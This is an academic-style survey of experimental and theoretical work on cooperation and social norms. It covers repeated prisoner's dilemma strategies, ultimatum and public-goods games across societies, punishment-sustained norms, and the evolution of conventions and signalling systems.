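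No subject built a semi-grim strategy, and only ten came within 25 percentage points of one. The most common kind of randomizing plan resembled tit-for-tat, cooperating more often after exploiting a partner than after being exploited. Yet when Romero and Rosokha applied the estimation method from the semi-grim research to the choices these plans produced, it identified semi-grim as one of the most popular strategies. Using the usual list of non-randomizing strategies was also misleading, because it counted randomizing versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger as the standard versions.

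Backhaus and Breitmoser respond that writing a plan for 20 matches changes the decision because it spreads the risk. A risky strategy that loses in one match may win in another. They note that cooperation after being exploited fell from 35% in ordinary play to 17% under the plans. Romero and Rosokha observed the same fall but think that deliberation and learning may also have contributed. They found that subjects' plans became less random over time, which is hard to explain by risk spreading alone.

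Both sides have good evidence that many people behave unpredictably after one player defects, but it is unclear whether they care who defected. Romero and Rosokha's results suggest that they do, at least when they have time to think. The results also show that the estimation method can find semi-grim players where there are none, which weakens the case for semi-grim in ordinary play but doesn't refute it.

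### Plans made along the way

Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had 58 two-person teams play at δ = 0.9 and recorded the messages teammates sent each other. Few teams made complete plans. A typical team agreed to cooperate for a few rounds and see what happened, then improvised if the other team did something unexpected. This suggests why the same behaviour can look like a fixed strategy to one researcher and randomness to another.

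Most teams began by defecting, mainly because they feared the other team would. Over half of these teams later switched to a cooperative strategy, and few switched back. Teams described their first attempts at cooperation as leading by example, hoping the other team would understand and follow. "This is all so hard without communication," one team wrote. Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals did. When teammates disagreed about changing course, they kept their existing approach 87% of the time.

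The standard estimation method gave more weight to tit-for-tat, and less to grim trigger, than the conversations suggested. Some subjects who appeared to play tit-for-tat were making one decision at a time as they tried to restore cooperation. Backhaus and Breitmoser's interpretation of randomness allows for this. They say subjects usually regard each choice as deliberate, and randomness is just the best description available to an outside observer.

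### Play with mistakes

Mistakes give experimenters more chances to see how people respond to defection. In 2012, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber published an experiment in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. The partner saw the resulting move but not the one the player had intended. Many subjects were lenient, waiting for a second or third defection before they punished, and many were forgiving, returning to cooperation after punishing.

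Tit-for-tat also seemed common, which was puzzling because it is never an equilibrium in that experiment. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, argue that some of the subjects who seemed to play it were using a different strategy, which they call Payback. Payback is essentially the one-round penance of the previous section, and it is an equilibrium in every treatment.

When Bigoni and colleagues added payback to the list of candidate strategies, the estimated share of tit-for-tat fell to zero in four of the six treatments. Payback's estimated share was between 7% and 17%, and it also better explained when people cooperated. The table covers the treatments in which the computer reversed one move in eight. Cooperating benefits the partner at a cost to the player.

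| Benefit divided by cost | First-round cooperation | Cooperation in all rounds | δ* for tit-for-tat | δ* for Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54% | 32% | Above 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 75% | 49% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 79% | 61% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 76% | 59% | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The actual δ was 0.875. Cooperation rose most between the first and second rows, where Payback becomes risk dominant. Tit-for-tat becomes risk dominant only in the third row. But when Bigoni and colleagues used a short list of four strategies and replaced tit-for-tat with Payback, the overall fit hardly changed. It can therefore be almost impossible to tell from records of play whether people are following a norm that compensates the victim or one that only retaliates.

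People can also reach similar levels of cooperation by different routes. In Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, players saw only a signal of each other's move, which was wrong a fifth of the time. In one treatment, the two players' signals always matched if their moves did, so mismatched signals proved that one of them had defected. More than half the subjects used this information, mostly to trigger permanent punishment. In the other treatment, mismatched signals didn't prove a defection, and cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, though δ was only 0.01 below the threshold. Subjects there cooperated just as much because they let more bad signals go unpunished.

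### Larger groups and predictable partners

Strategic risk grows with the number of players. If each of the other players is independently as likely to use grim trigger as to always defect, the chance that all of them will cooperate is 1/2 in a pair but only 1/256 in a group of nine. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested groups of two, three, four, six and nine, with payoffs that kept the equilibrium threshold the same for every size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about the other players. Letting people choose intermediate levels of cooperation, which might have helped them build trust gradually, reduced cooperation sharply.

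*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) instead removed the uncertainty about partners. It told subjects that their partner was a computer programmed to play grim trigger, and explained what that meant. The single best policy is then to cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it is below. Among students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. This is a much stronger response to δ than in games between people, so uncertainty about human partners seems to hold cooperation back.

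But only 1% to 3% of subjects in the three groups tested followed the best policy throughout. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the computer would never cooperate again. Many also began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, and they did this more as they gained experience. If people choose different strategies even when only one is best, the number of equilibria can't be the only reason they differ in the ordinary game.

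### One strategy, one outcome or neither

Experienced subjects don't converge on one strategy. When Romero and Rosokha extrapolated the changes in their subjects' plans, they arrived at a mixture of tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection. Cooperators have little reason to choose between the first two, since both lead to the same moves as long as nobody defects. Backhaus and Breitmoser's account implies more agreement, because their cooperators follow roughly the same rule after the first round, but the two researchers also find that some people always defect.

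Outcomes vary less than the folk theorem allows. Most of the common strategies lead to steady cooperation or steady defection when both players use the same one, and turn-taking is rare even where it is the only way to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment at δ = 0.75 in which the payoffs changed so that players could sustain turn-taking but no longer mutual cooperation. Cooperation fell quickly, and there was little sign of turn-taking. Unequal norms may be rare partly because researchers pair strangers and give them the same payoffs, so nothing marks out one player as the one who should get more.

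Whether a group ends up cooperating or defecting depends partly on luck. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a match by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to start by cooperating after a match of 15 rounds than after one of five, even though the length was random. When δ and the payoffs strongly favour cooperation or defection, these chance events should matter little. But if people are nearly undecided at the start about whether cooperation is worth the risk, a few early encounters could lead one group to cooperate and another, with the same payoffs and δ, to defect.

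## Bargaining and punishment games in different societies

Groups with the same payoffs can develop different norms by chance or because their members start with different expectations. Most laboratory experiments recruit students, whose lives are much more alike than those of people in general. To find out how much norms vary, anthropologists and economists have run two simple games in villages, herding camps and cities around the world.

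### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two players have one chance to divide a sum, say 10 coins. The proposer offers the responder some of it. If the responder accepts, they divide the coins as proposed. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

Every split is a Nash equilibrium outcome. Suppose the responder will accept 4 coins or more and reject anything less, and the proposer offers 4. The proposer would get nothing by offering less and fewer than 6 coins by offering more, and the responder would lose 4 coins by rejecting the offer. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, and the same reasoning works for any other number.

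Subgame perfection removes almost all of these equilibria if the players care only about money. A responder offered 1 coin gets 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so the threat to reject isn't credible. The proposer therefore offers 1 coin, or none if the responder would accept even that. Unlike a repeated game, this one has no later rounds that could make carrying out the threat worthwhile.

In the ultimatum game, students most often offer half the money. Their offers average 40 to 45%, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income hardly changes this pattern. Because students in cities as far apart as Pittsburgh, Ljubljana and Tokyo behaved similarly, many researchers concluded that people everywhere had similar ideas of fairness.

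In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich got a very different result among the Machiguenga, who farm small forest plots in the Peruvian Amazon. Their offers averaged 26%, the most common offer was 15%, and responders rejected only one offer out of 21. Henrich then repeated the experiment with anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles (Henrich and Smith, 2004, *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*). The students came from a community of about the same size, knew the experimenter, and played for $160, about as many days' pay as the Machiguenga stake. Their offers averaged 48%.

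### Fifteen small-scale societies

Twelve field researchers then ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results for 564 pairs. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided a sum worth at least a day's wages. The table shows nine of the societies, with students in Pittsburgh for comparison.

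| Society | Mean offer | Most common offer | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 20% and 50% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 30% and 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
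| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20, to offers the experimenter made up |
| Students, Pittsburgh | 45% | 50% | 6 of 27 |

Responders varied as much as proposers. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30%, yet responders accepted nearly all of them. Hadza responders rejected 9 of the 21 offers that were 20% or less. Among the Au and Gnau, responders rejected offers above 50% about as often as offers below it. Henrich and colleagues connect this to gift-giving in Melanesia, where anyone who accepts a large gift is obliged to repay it when the giver asks, even at an inconvenient time.

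The Hadza and the Aché have both lived by foraging, but they share food differently. Aché hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, and the camp divides it equally among the other households. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters, and they share largely because they fear gossip and ostracism. In the ultimatum game, Aché proposers made generous offers, and nobody rejected them. Many Hadza proposers made low offers, and several got nothing because their offers were rejected.

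A proposer may make a generous offer out of fear of rejection rather than a wish to be fair. In most of the groups where Henrich and colleagues could estimate the most profitable offer, the average offer exceeded it. Ordinary dislike of risk would have to be implausibly strong to explain the gap, and in the two societies where the researchers measured it, people liked risk. But proposers didn't know how likely responders were to reject, and in several societies the average offer was just above what a very pessimistic proposer would have chosen.

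### Markets and shared work

Henrich and colleagues looked for features of a society that predict its offers. They ranked the societies by payoffs to cooperation, meaning how far people's livelihood depends on working with others outside the immediate family, and by an index of market integration that also took in settlement size and political complexity. Whale hunting on Lamalera requires large crews, so it came top on the first ranking, while Machiguenga families can provide for themselves and came near the bottom. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure. Together the two rankings account for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. (The first report on the project, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, gave 68%, using a simpler measure of market integration.)

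The field researchers produced most of these rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. The method is subjective, but Henrich and colleagues found that swapping any two adjacent societies in a ranking made little difference to the results. More puzzlingly, the pattern largely disappears within societies. People who worked for wages generally offered no more than their neighbours did, and people in Tsimane villages near the market town offered no more than those in remote ones. If markets encourage fair offers, they probably do so through norms that a whole community shares. It's also possible that communities with such norms find it easier to trade.

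The correlation alone is not evidence of many equilibria. If whalers share generously because whaling needs large crews, they are in a different situation from forest gardeners, and other whalers might arrive at the same norm. But the ranking of payoffs to cooperation partly measures how much people already cooperate. The Achuar and the Quichua of Conambo in Ecuador live together and intermarry, yet the Achuar rank much higher on payoffs to cooperation. That difference may result from their norms rather than cause them.

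### Fines from bystanders

A second round of fieldwork between 2001 and 2005 used stricter methods. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) describes games in fifteen societies, two of them in the United States, with subjects drawn at random from each community's adults. Responders said in advance which of eleven possible offers they would accept, so the researchers learned how they would treat low offers even where proposers made none.

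Average offers still varied widely, from 25% among the Maragoli of Kenya to 51% among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. Three societies took part in both rounds. The average offer barely changed among the Au, from 43% to 44%, but it fell from 33% to 26% among the Hadza and from 37% to 27% among the Tsimane. A gap of ten points between two societies may therefore mean little, though a gap of twenty-five is harder to dismiss.

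Many responders also rejected offers that were too high. Some did so outside New Guinea, in Ghana's capital, Accra, and in a Colombian fishing community, so Melanesian gift-giving can't be the whole explanation.

A new game added a bystander, who received half as much money as the proposer and responder had to divide. The bystander could pay a fifth of this money to have the proposer fined 30% of the amount being divided. Fining brought the bystander no material benefit, and the responder had no say. The lowest offer that bystanders would leave unpunished averaged 41% among the Gusii of Kenya and 4% among the Tsimane.

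A person's society predicted punishment better than generosity. In regressions by Barr and colleagues, society accounted for 10% of the variation in what people gave when the other player couldn't refuse, 23% in ultimatum offers, 28% in the lowest offers responders would accept, and 33% in the lowest offers bystanders would let pass without imposing a fine.

### Public goods and antisocial punishment

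Public-goods games require players to create a benefit together, not just divide an existing sum as in the ultimatum game. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each player chose how many tokens to keep and contributed the rest to a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it.

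The game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything earns 20 + 0.4 × 60, or 44. If nobody contributes, each earns 20.

Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent took three from the target. By backward induction, selfish players who knew when the game would end would never punish or contribute.

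The experiment involved 1,120 students of similar age and social class in 16 participant pools. The table gives average contributions out of 20 for eight of the pools.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
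| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In games without punishment, contributions fell over time in almost every pool. When punishment was allowed, they held steady or rose in all of the pools, but their level ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston. Punishment raised contributions in 11 pools compared with the games without it, and made no significant difference in the other five.

The pools differed only slightly in how they punished people who contributed less than the punisher. They differed far more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which falls on people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some pools players punished generous members as heavily as free riders. The more antisocial punishment a pool had, the less its members contributed (rank correlation −0.90).

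Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, perhaps because they guessed that high contributors had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

These differences are better evidence of many equilibria than the ultimatum offers, because the players faced identical token payoffs for ten rounds and settled at different contribution levels. Among groups from the same pool, those that began one token higher contributed about 0.7 tokens more on average in later rounds. This could partly reflect who was in each group, since generous people tend to start high and stay high.

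### How punishment can support almost any norm

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, gives a general reason why societies might enforce very different norms. Their model assumes that successful strategies spread through a population, so it doesn't require people to calculate far ahead.

Imagine a group of ten with a custom of wearing a heavy ceremonial coat, which costs each wearer 10 tokens and benefits nobody. As in the public-goods experiment, a member can spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The argument then has four steps:

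1. If everyone punishes people who go without the coat, a violator saves 10 tokens and loses 27. Wearing the coat pays.
2. Punishing has a cost too. When someone breaks the custom by mistake, a member who leaves the punishment to others saves a token. Such members do slightly better and spread. Once only three punishers are left, they can take at most 9 tokens from a violator, so the custom collapses.
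3. Now suppose the members also punish anyone who fails to punish, and anyone who spares a shirker, as in Aumann and Shapley's version of the folk theorem. Shirking saves 1 token and costs far more, so it doesn't pay at any stage.
4. None of these steps depends on what the custom is. The coat could be replaced by digging irrigation ditches, or by refusing to dig them, and the sums would be the same.

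The custom survives as long as people lose less by following it than they would from the punishment for breaking it. A group without the custom also stays that way, because a lone enforcer would spend 9 tokens a round punishing everyone else, and they would still do better by not changing. Whether a group ends up with the custom therefore depends on where it started. Punishment can even sustain a custom that leaves every member worse off than they would be without it.

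The third step is the most doubtful because it requires people to keep track of who punished whom, and to care. Henrich and Boyd (2001) regard an endless chain of punishments as unsatisfactory and propose a way to end it. Each further stage gives people fewer offences to punish, so they gain less by shirking. At some stage, even a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs that gain. Once people reliably punish at that stage, the earlier stages hold as well. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If people acquire norms partly through upbringing and partly by copying those who do well, norms that harm both the individual and the group can be stable.

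Herrmann and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the third step, because players never learned who had punished whom and so couldn't single out anyone who had failed to punish. Players must therefore have punished for some reason other than fear of being punished if they didn't.

### Competition between groups

If punishment can support almost any norm, it can't by itself explain why so many lasting norms are useful. One proposal is cultural group selection, which Henrich (2003) uses in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation* to explain both how cooperative people are and how much cooperation varies between groups.

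Suppose different groups have settled on different norms, and punishment and imitation keep each norm in place. Newcomers adopt the local norm, so migration between groups doesn't erase the differences between them. (Genetic differences between neighbouring groups are much harder to preserve, because migrants bring their genes with them.) Groups with productive norms then grow faster, win more conflicts, or attract more migrants or imitators. Over time their norms replace the others, even though no individual gains by breaking the local norm.

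With the payoffs in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, a group that contributes the Boston average earns 30.8 tokens per person each round before the cost of punishment, and a group that contributes the Athens average earns 23.4. If real communities differed this much, competition between them could favour the Boston norm. But it would not favour either of two equally productive norms. For example, villages with the same harvest can divide the crop in different shares, and neither has an advantage over the other.

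The fieldwork provides some evidence for the first part of this account. In southern Chile, Mapuche farmers and their non-Mapuche neighbours, the Huinca, have lived side by side and intermarried for at least a century. In a public-goods game played once, the Mapuche contributed about a third of their money and the Huinca 58%. Norms can evidently stay different despite close contact, but the persistence of the less cooperative pattern after a hundred years also suggests that competition is slow. None of these experiments followed groups long enough to see one norm replace another.

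Other researchers doubt that cooperation needs such a process. They argue that people everywhere share an evolved psychology for working in groups and dealing with free riders. This would explain why punishment of low contributors is widespread, but not why antisocial punishment varies so much between societies.

### Other explanations of the differences

Variation between societies is evidence of many equilibria only if people with the same aims, in the same situation, could have settled on either of two norms. People in different societies might instead want different things. Barr and colleagues tested this with a model in which everyone dislikes inequality, but some societies dislike it more than others. A player's utility is the player's own payoff minus α times the variance of all the players' payoffs. With two players and a sum of 1, an offer of *x* gives the responder

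*x* − (α/4)(1 − 2*x*)².

If α is 4, the model predicts that a proposer whose offer can't be refused gives 37.5%, which is close to the average across the societies studied. The proposer offers the same share in the ultimatum game, where the responder accepts 25% or more. The model predicts a single subgame-perfect outcome for each value of α, so if it is right, societies differ in their preferences and not in which equilibrium they reached.

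A model that assumes people dislike inequality predicts offers well. Societies that gave more when the other player couldn't refuse also offered more in the ultimatum game, in almost exactly the predicted proportion. The model predicts punishment less well. Generous societies were no more likely than others to reject low offers. When bystanders could fine proposers, the model predicted no fines, because proposers should foresee and avoid them, yet bystanders would have fined 30% of all possible offers. A dislike of inequality also doesn't easily explain the Maragoli results. Their proposers offered less when responders could refuse (25%) than when they couldn't (35%), and about half of the possible pairings of proposers and responders would have ended in rejection.

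A society's equilibrium may also shape its members' preferences. Henrich and colleagues argue that children absorb the norms around them and come to want to follow them for their own sake. A taste for equality would then be an internalized norm of equal sharing. This is plausible and fits evidence that children imitate both generous and selfish adults, but it makes the two explanations hard to tell apart using one-shot games.

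Another possibility, suggested by Henrich and colleagues, is that players interpreted an unfamiliar game by comparing it to a situation they knew. The Orma named the public-goods game after the harambee, a collection that villages hold to pay for a road or a school, and contributed 58% on average. Wealthier Orma men contributed more, although wealth didn't predict contributions or offers in any of the other data sets. The Machiguenga might have contributed more if they had an institution like the harambee. The experiments would then show which customs people have to draw on, and only indirectly what they would do in a dilemma they knew well.

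The researcher who explained the ultimatum game to the Aché compared it to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, which may partly explain their generous offers. Henrich turned away several Machiguenga who still couldn't answer practice questions after half an hour of explanation. But differences in method can't explain all the variation between societies. One researcher used the same procedure with the Achuar and the Quichua, who offered 43% and 25%. He also paired players at random across the two groups, so proposers from both faced the same risk of rejection.

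However, that comparison rests on about 15 pairs from each group, and some samples were even smaller. The fifteen-society study averaged 38 pairs per society, more than the 29 in the main earlier study of students in four countries, so small samples are unlikely to explain the whole range. But most of the variation in individual offers was between people in the same society, and a proposer's society explained only about 12% of it in the first round of fieldwork.

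Some of the remaining variation is between villages. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of a person's offer was their village. Offers averaged 40% in the largest Hadza camp and 27% in the smaller ones, although people move between camps all the time. Local variation like this fits the idea of many equilibria, since neighbouring villages share a language, a climate and a way of life. It also means that a difference between two societies may be a difference between the places where researchers ran the game.

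### What the societies had in common

In every society, people's behavior differed from what the selfish model predicts. Proposers rarely offered the smallest possible amount, even where responders would probably have accepted it. The Machiguenga contributed less to the public good than any other group in the study, but 62% of Machiguenga players still gave something. Average ultimatum offers ranged from about a quarter to a little over half of the sum, a much narrower range than the game's Nash equilibria allow.

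Students in all 16 pools punished free riders to a broadly similar degree. In every society in the second round, bystanders were more willing to fine a proposer for giving too little than for giving too much.

In the second round, responders in every society except the Hadza and the Sursurunga were always willing to accept an equal split. Inequality aversion or a norm of equal sharing would explain this. An equal split is also the division that stands out most when two strangers have no other basis for a claim, though what stands out can differ between cultures.

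## Signalling systems, driving sides and crop shares as conventions

When two societies divide money differently, it is hard to tell whether they have reached different equilibria or want different things. It is easier to tell when people's interests coincide and they only need to match one another, as when they choose which side of the road to drive on or which call warns of leopards. If groups with the same aims still end up with different rules, their aims can't explain the difference.

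### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis proposed the most influential definition of a convention in 1969. It concerns people who keep facing the same kind of situation, such as meeting traffic coming the other way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in their behaviour is a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
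3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, as long as at least all but one do;
5. there is some incompatible regularity that everyone would want all to follow if at least all but one followed that instead.

The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. The fourth excludes tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each player always prefers the other to cooperate, even when the rule requires the other to retaliate. Robert Sugden and others would drop the fourth condition to count such cases as conventions.

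Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without this condition, a driver could expect others to keep right but suspect that they expect the driver to keep left, and would then have reason to fear that they will swerve.

Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, among others, reject this condition. In a large society almost nothing is common knowledge in the strict sense, because nobody can check what all the others know about each other's knowledge, yet drivers still coordinate. Tyler Burge objected that people needn't even know that an alternative exists. Members of an isolated society might believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language would still be conventional because historical accident produced it and they could have learned another with about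 the same effort.

Learning models support the critics. Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) showed that people can come to coordinate without common knowledge if each responds sensibly to incomplete information about what others did in the past.

### A code that nobody agreed on

Language poses a special problem for any theory of conventions, because people can't agree on what their first words mean without already having words. Bertrand Russell joked about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" resolving to call a cow a cow. Lewis answered the problem with a signalling game.

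One player, the sender, sees whether a leopard or an eagle is near, and the two are equally likely. The sender then gives one of two calls, A or B. The receiver hears the call but can't see the predator, and either climbs a tree, which is right for leopards, or hides in a bush, which is right for eagles. Both players gain if the receiver's act is right, and neither gains otherwise. The sender and receiver each have four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs. The table gives the fraction of rounds in which each pair succeeds.

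| Sender's rule | A: climb, B: hide | A: hide, B: climb | Always climb | Always hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A for leopard, B for eagle** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **B for leopard, A for eagle** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Always A** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Always B** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two pairs of strategies succeed every time. Lewis called them signalling systems, and they differ only in what each call means. Four other pairs are also Nash equilibria. In these, the sender always gives the same call and the receiver always does the same thing. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver learns nothing from a call that never varies and the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores the calls.

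Brian Skyrms asked whether creatures that don't reason about each other could find a signalling system. One test is replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. To simplify, suppose everyone already uses one of the two perfect systems, both when sending and when receiving, and a fraction *x* uses the first. Its users understand only each other, so they succeed in a fraction *x* of their encounters, and the rest succeed in a fraction 1 − *x*. The first group's share then grows at the rate

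*x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1),

which is positive when *x* is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. A population that starts at 51% ends at 100%, and one that starts at 49% ends at 0%.

The result still holds when all sixteen combinations are available. Skyrms reports in *Signals* that the average payoff rises along every path, so the population can't cycle, and that every equilibrium except the two signalling systems is unstable. If calls match predators even slightly more often than chance, receivers who heed them do better, and then so do senders who strengthen the match. Which system the population reaches depends on where it starts. Skyrms called this a "matter of chance, not of salience", meaning that neither system needs to stand out.

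Two individuals can arrive at a signalling system by simple trial and error. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) gave the sender an urn for each state of the world, holding one ball for each signal, and the receiver an urn for each signal, holding one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn to choose a signal or act. Both then return their balls, and if they succeeded, each adds another of the same kind to the urn.

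Suppose that in the first round a leopard appears, the sender gives call A and the receiver climbs. The next time a leopard appears, the sender gives call A with probability 2/3, and the receiver climbs in response with probability 2/3. The receiver might also climb after call B, so the total chance of success is 4/9 + 1/6, or about 0.61, up from 0.5. Argiento and colleagues proved that the success rate tends to 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. A call therefore gets its meaning from the players' past successes, and a second pair of learners has an even chance of ending up with the opposite code.

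A population need not share one signalling system if its members can choose whom to interact with. In the model of *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), some agents send signals using one of two signalling systems and interpret them using the other. They can't understand each other, but they communicate perfectly with agents who have the reverse combination, and they learn to visit those agents almost exclusively.

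Sugden doubts that such models entirely avoid assuming a shared psychology. Any run of past experience fits many patterns, such as "A means leopard" and "A means leopard until Friday", and learners coordinate only if they extrapolate the same one. The urn model assumes that they do, since both players treat every leopard as the same event. On this view, chance can determine which code emerges, but only if the learners already classify events in the same way.

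### Where learning falls short

With three states, three signals and three acts, each player has 27 rules. Of the 729 pairs of rules, six are perfect signalling systems, one for each way of matching signals to states. But learners can now get stuck in an arrangement called partial pooling.

Suppose the sender gives call A for both leopards and eagles, and either B or C for snakes. On hearing A, the receiver guesses between leopard and eagle, and on hearing B or C, responds as if to a snake. They always succeed with snakes and succeed half the time with the other two, so if the three are equally common, their success rate is 2/3. The sender can't improve this by using B for eagles, because the receiver would take it to mean a snake. Nor can the receiver gain by treating B as an eagle call, because the sender uses it only for snakes. If the sender used only B for snakes, C could drift into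 a new meaning and let them do better, but using both calls for snakes prevents this.

Argiento and colleagues saw simulations end in partial pooling but suspected that slow learning might have made these states look final. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, showed that learners do reach partial pooling with positive probability. The same holds for every other arrangement in which no state with more than one signal uses a signal that also stands for another state. For three states, these arrangements are the six perfect codes and nine imperfect ones, one for each choice of the state with two signals and the signal with two meanings.

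Evolution has the same weakness. Huttegger (2007) found in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that partial communication can evolve with positive probability, and Pawlowitsch (2008) reached a similar conclusion.

Unequal probabilities can prevent communication even with two states. If nine predators in ten are leopards, a receiver who ignores the calls and always climbs is right 90% of the time. Hiding after call B is worthwhile only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to use that call for an eagle as for a leopard. A slight chance correlation between calls and predators, which was enough to start communication when leopards and eagles were equally common, is therefore no longer enough. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that learners sometimes keep ignoring the calls, so two populations in the same forest could differ in whether they communicate.

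### Counting the mistakes

Once a convention is in place, nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it, but several people might abandon it by mistake at the same time. Young used this possibility to compare conventions, as did Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, working independently in the same year. A state is stochastically stable if a population spends most of its time there when mistakes are rare.

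The following numbers fit an example about money in Young's *Social Norms* (2007). People can trade with paper notes or with gold. Notes are worth 6 in trade if the other person accepts them, and nothing otherwise. Gold is worth 2 in trade, plus 3 as jewellery whatever the other person does.

| | Other uses notes | Other uses gold |
|---|---|---|
| **Use notes** | 6 | 0 |
| **Use gold** | 3 | 5 |

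Everyone would be better off if all used notes. But gold is risk dominant, since against someone equally likely to use either, it earns 4 on average and notes earn 3. If a fraction *p* of people use notes, notes are the better choice when

6*p* ≥ 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 5/8.

In a village of ten, everyone chooses the best reply to the previous round, but each person has a 5% chance of choosing the other currency by mistake. If all use notes, four simultaneous mistakes leave only six people using them, which is below the 5/8 needed to make notes the best reply, so the village switches to gold in the next round. Switching back takes seven simultaneous mistakes. Four or more mistakes happen about once in a thousand rounds, and seven or more about once in 12 million. The village will therefore use gold nearly all the time, and gold's share of the time grows as mistakes become rarer.

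The link with risk dominance holds in all games with two options and identical players. The risk-dominant option is the better choice when half the population uses it. The population therefore switches to it after mistakes by less than half its members, but switches away only after mistakes by more than half.

The same counting favours equal contracts over unequal ones. Suppose landowners and tenants can use one of three contracts, worth 5 to the landowner and 1 to the tenant, 3 to each, or 1 to the landowner and 5 to the tenant. Both get nothing if they propose different contracts. Under the first contract, tenants get so little that they will switch to the third once more than a sixth of landowners propose it. Under the equal contract, neither side switches until more than three eighths of the other side proposes something else. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*,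 calculates that the equal contract is stochastically stable and the other two are not.

These predictions depend on how likely mistakes are under each convention. If villagers make mistakes 1% of the time when using notes but 10% of the time when using gold, seven mistakes with gold become more likely than four with notes, and the village mostly uses notes. The theory also doesn't predict which of two equally good conventions will prevail. If both currencies had the same payoffs, leaving either one would take the same number of mistakes, and over a long enough period the village would spend half its time with each.

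### How long selection takes

In a large population, this kind of selection can be too slow to matter. A village of a hundred people instead of ten would abandon notes only after 38 simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 10²³ rounds at an error rate of 5%. A society that began with notes would in practice keep them forever, and its starting point would explain its currency better than stochastic stability would.

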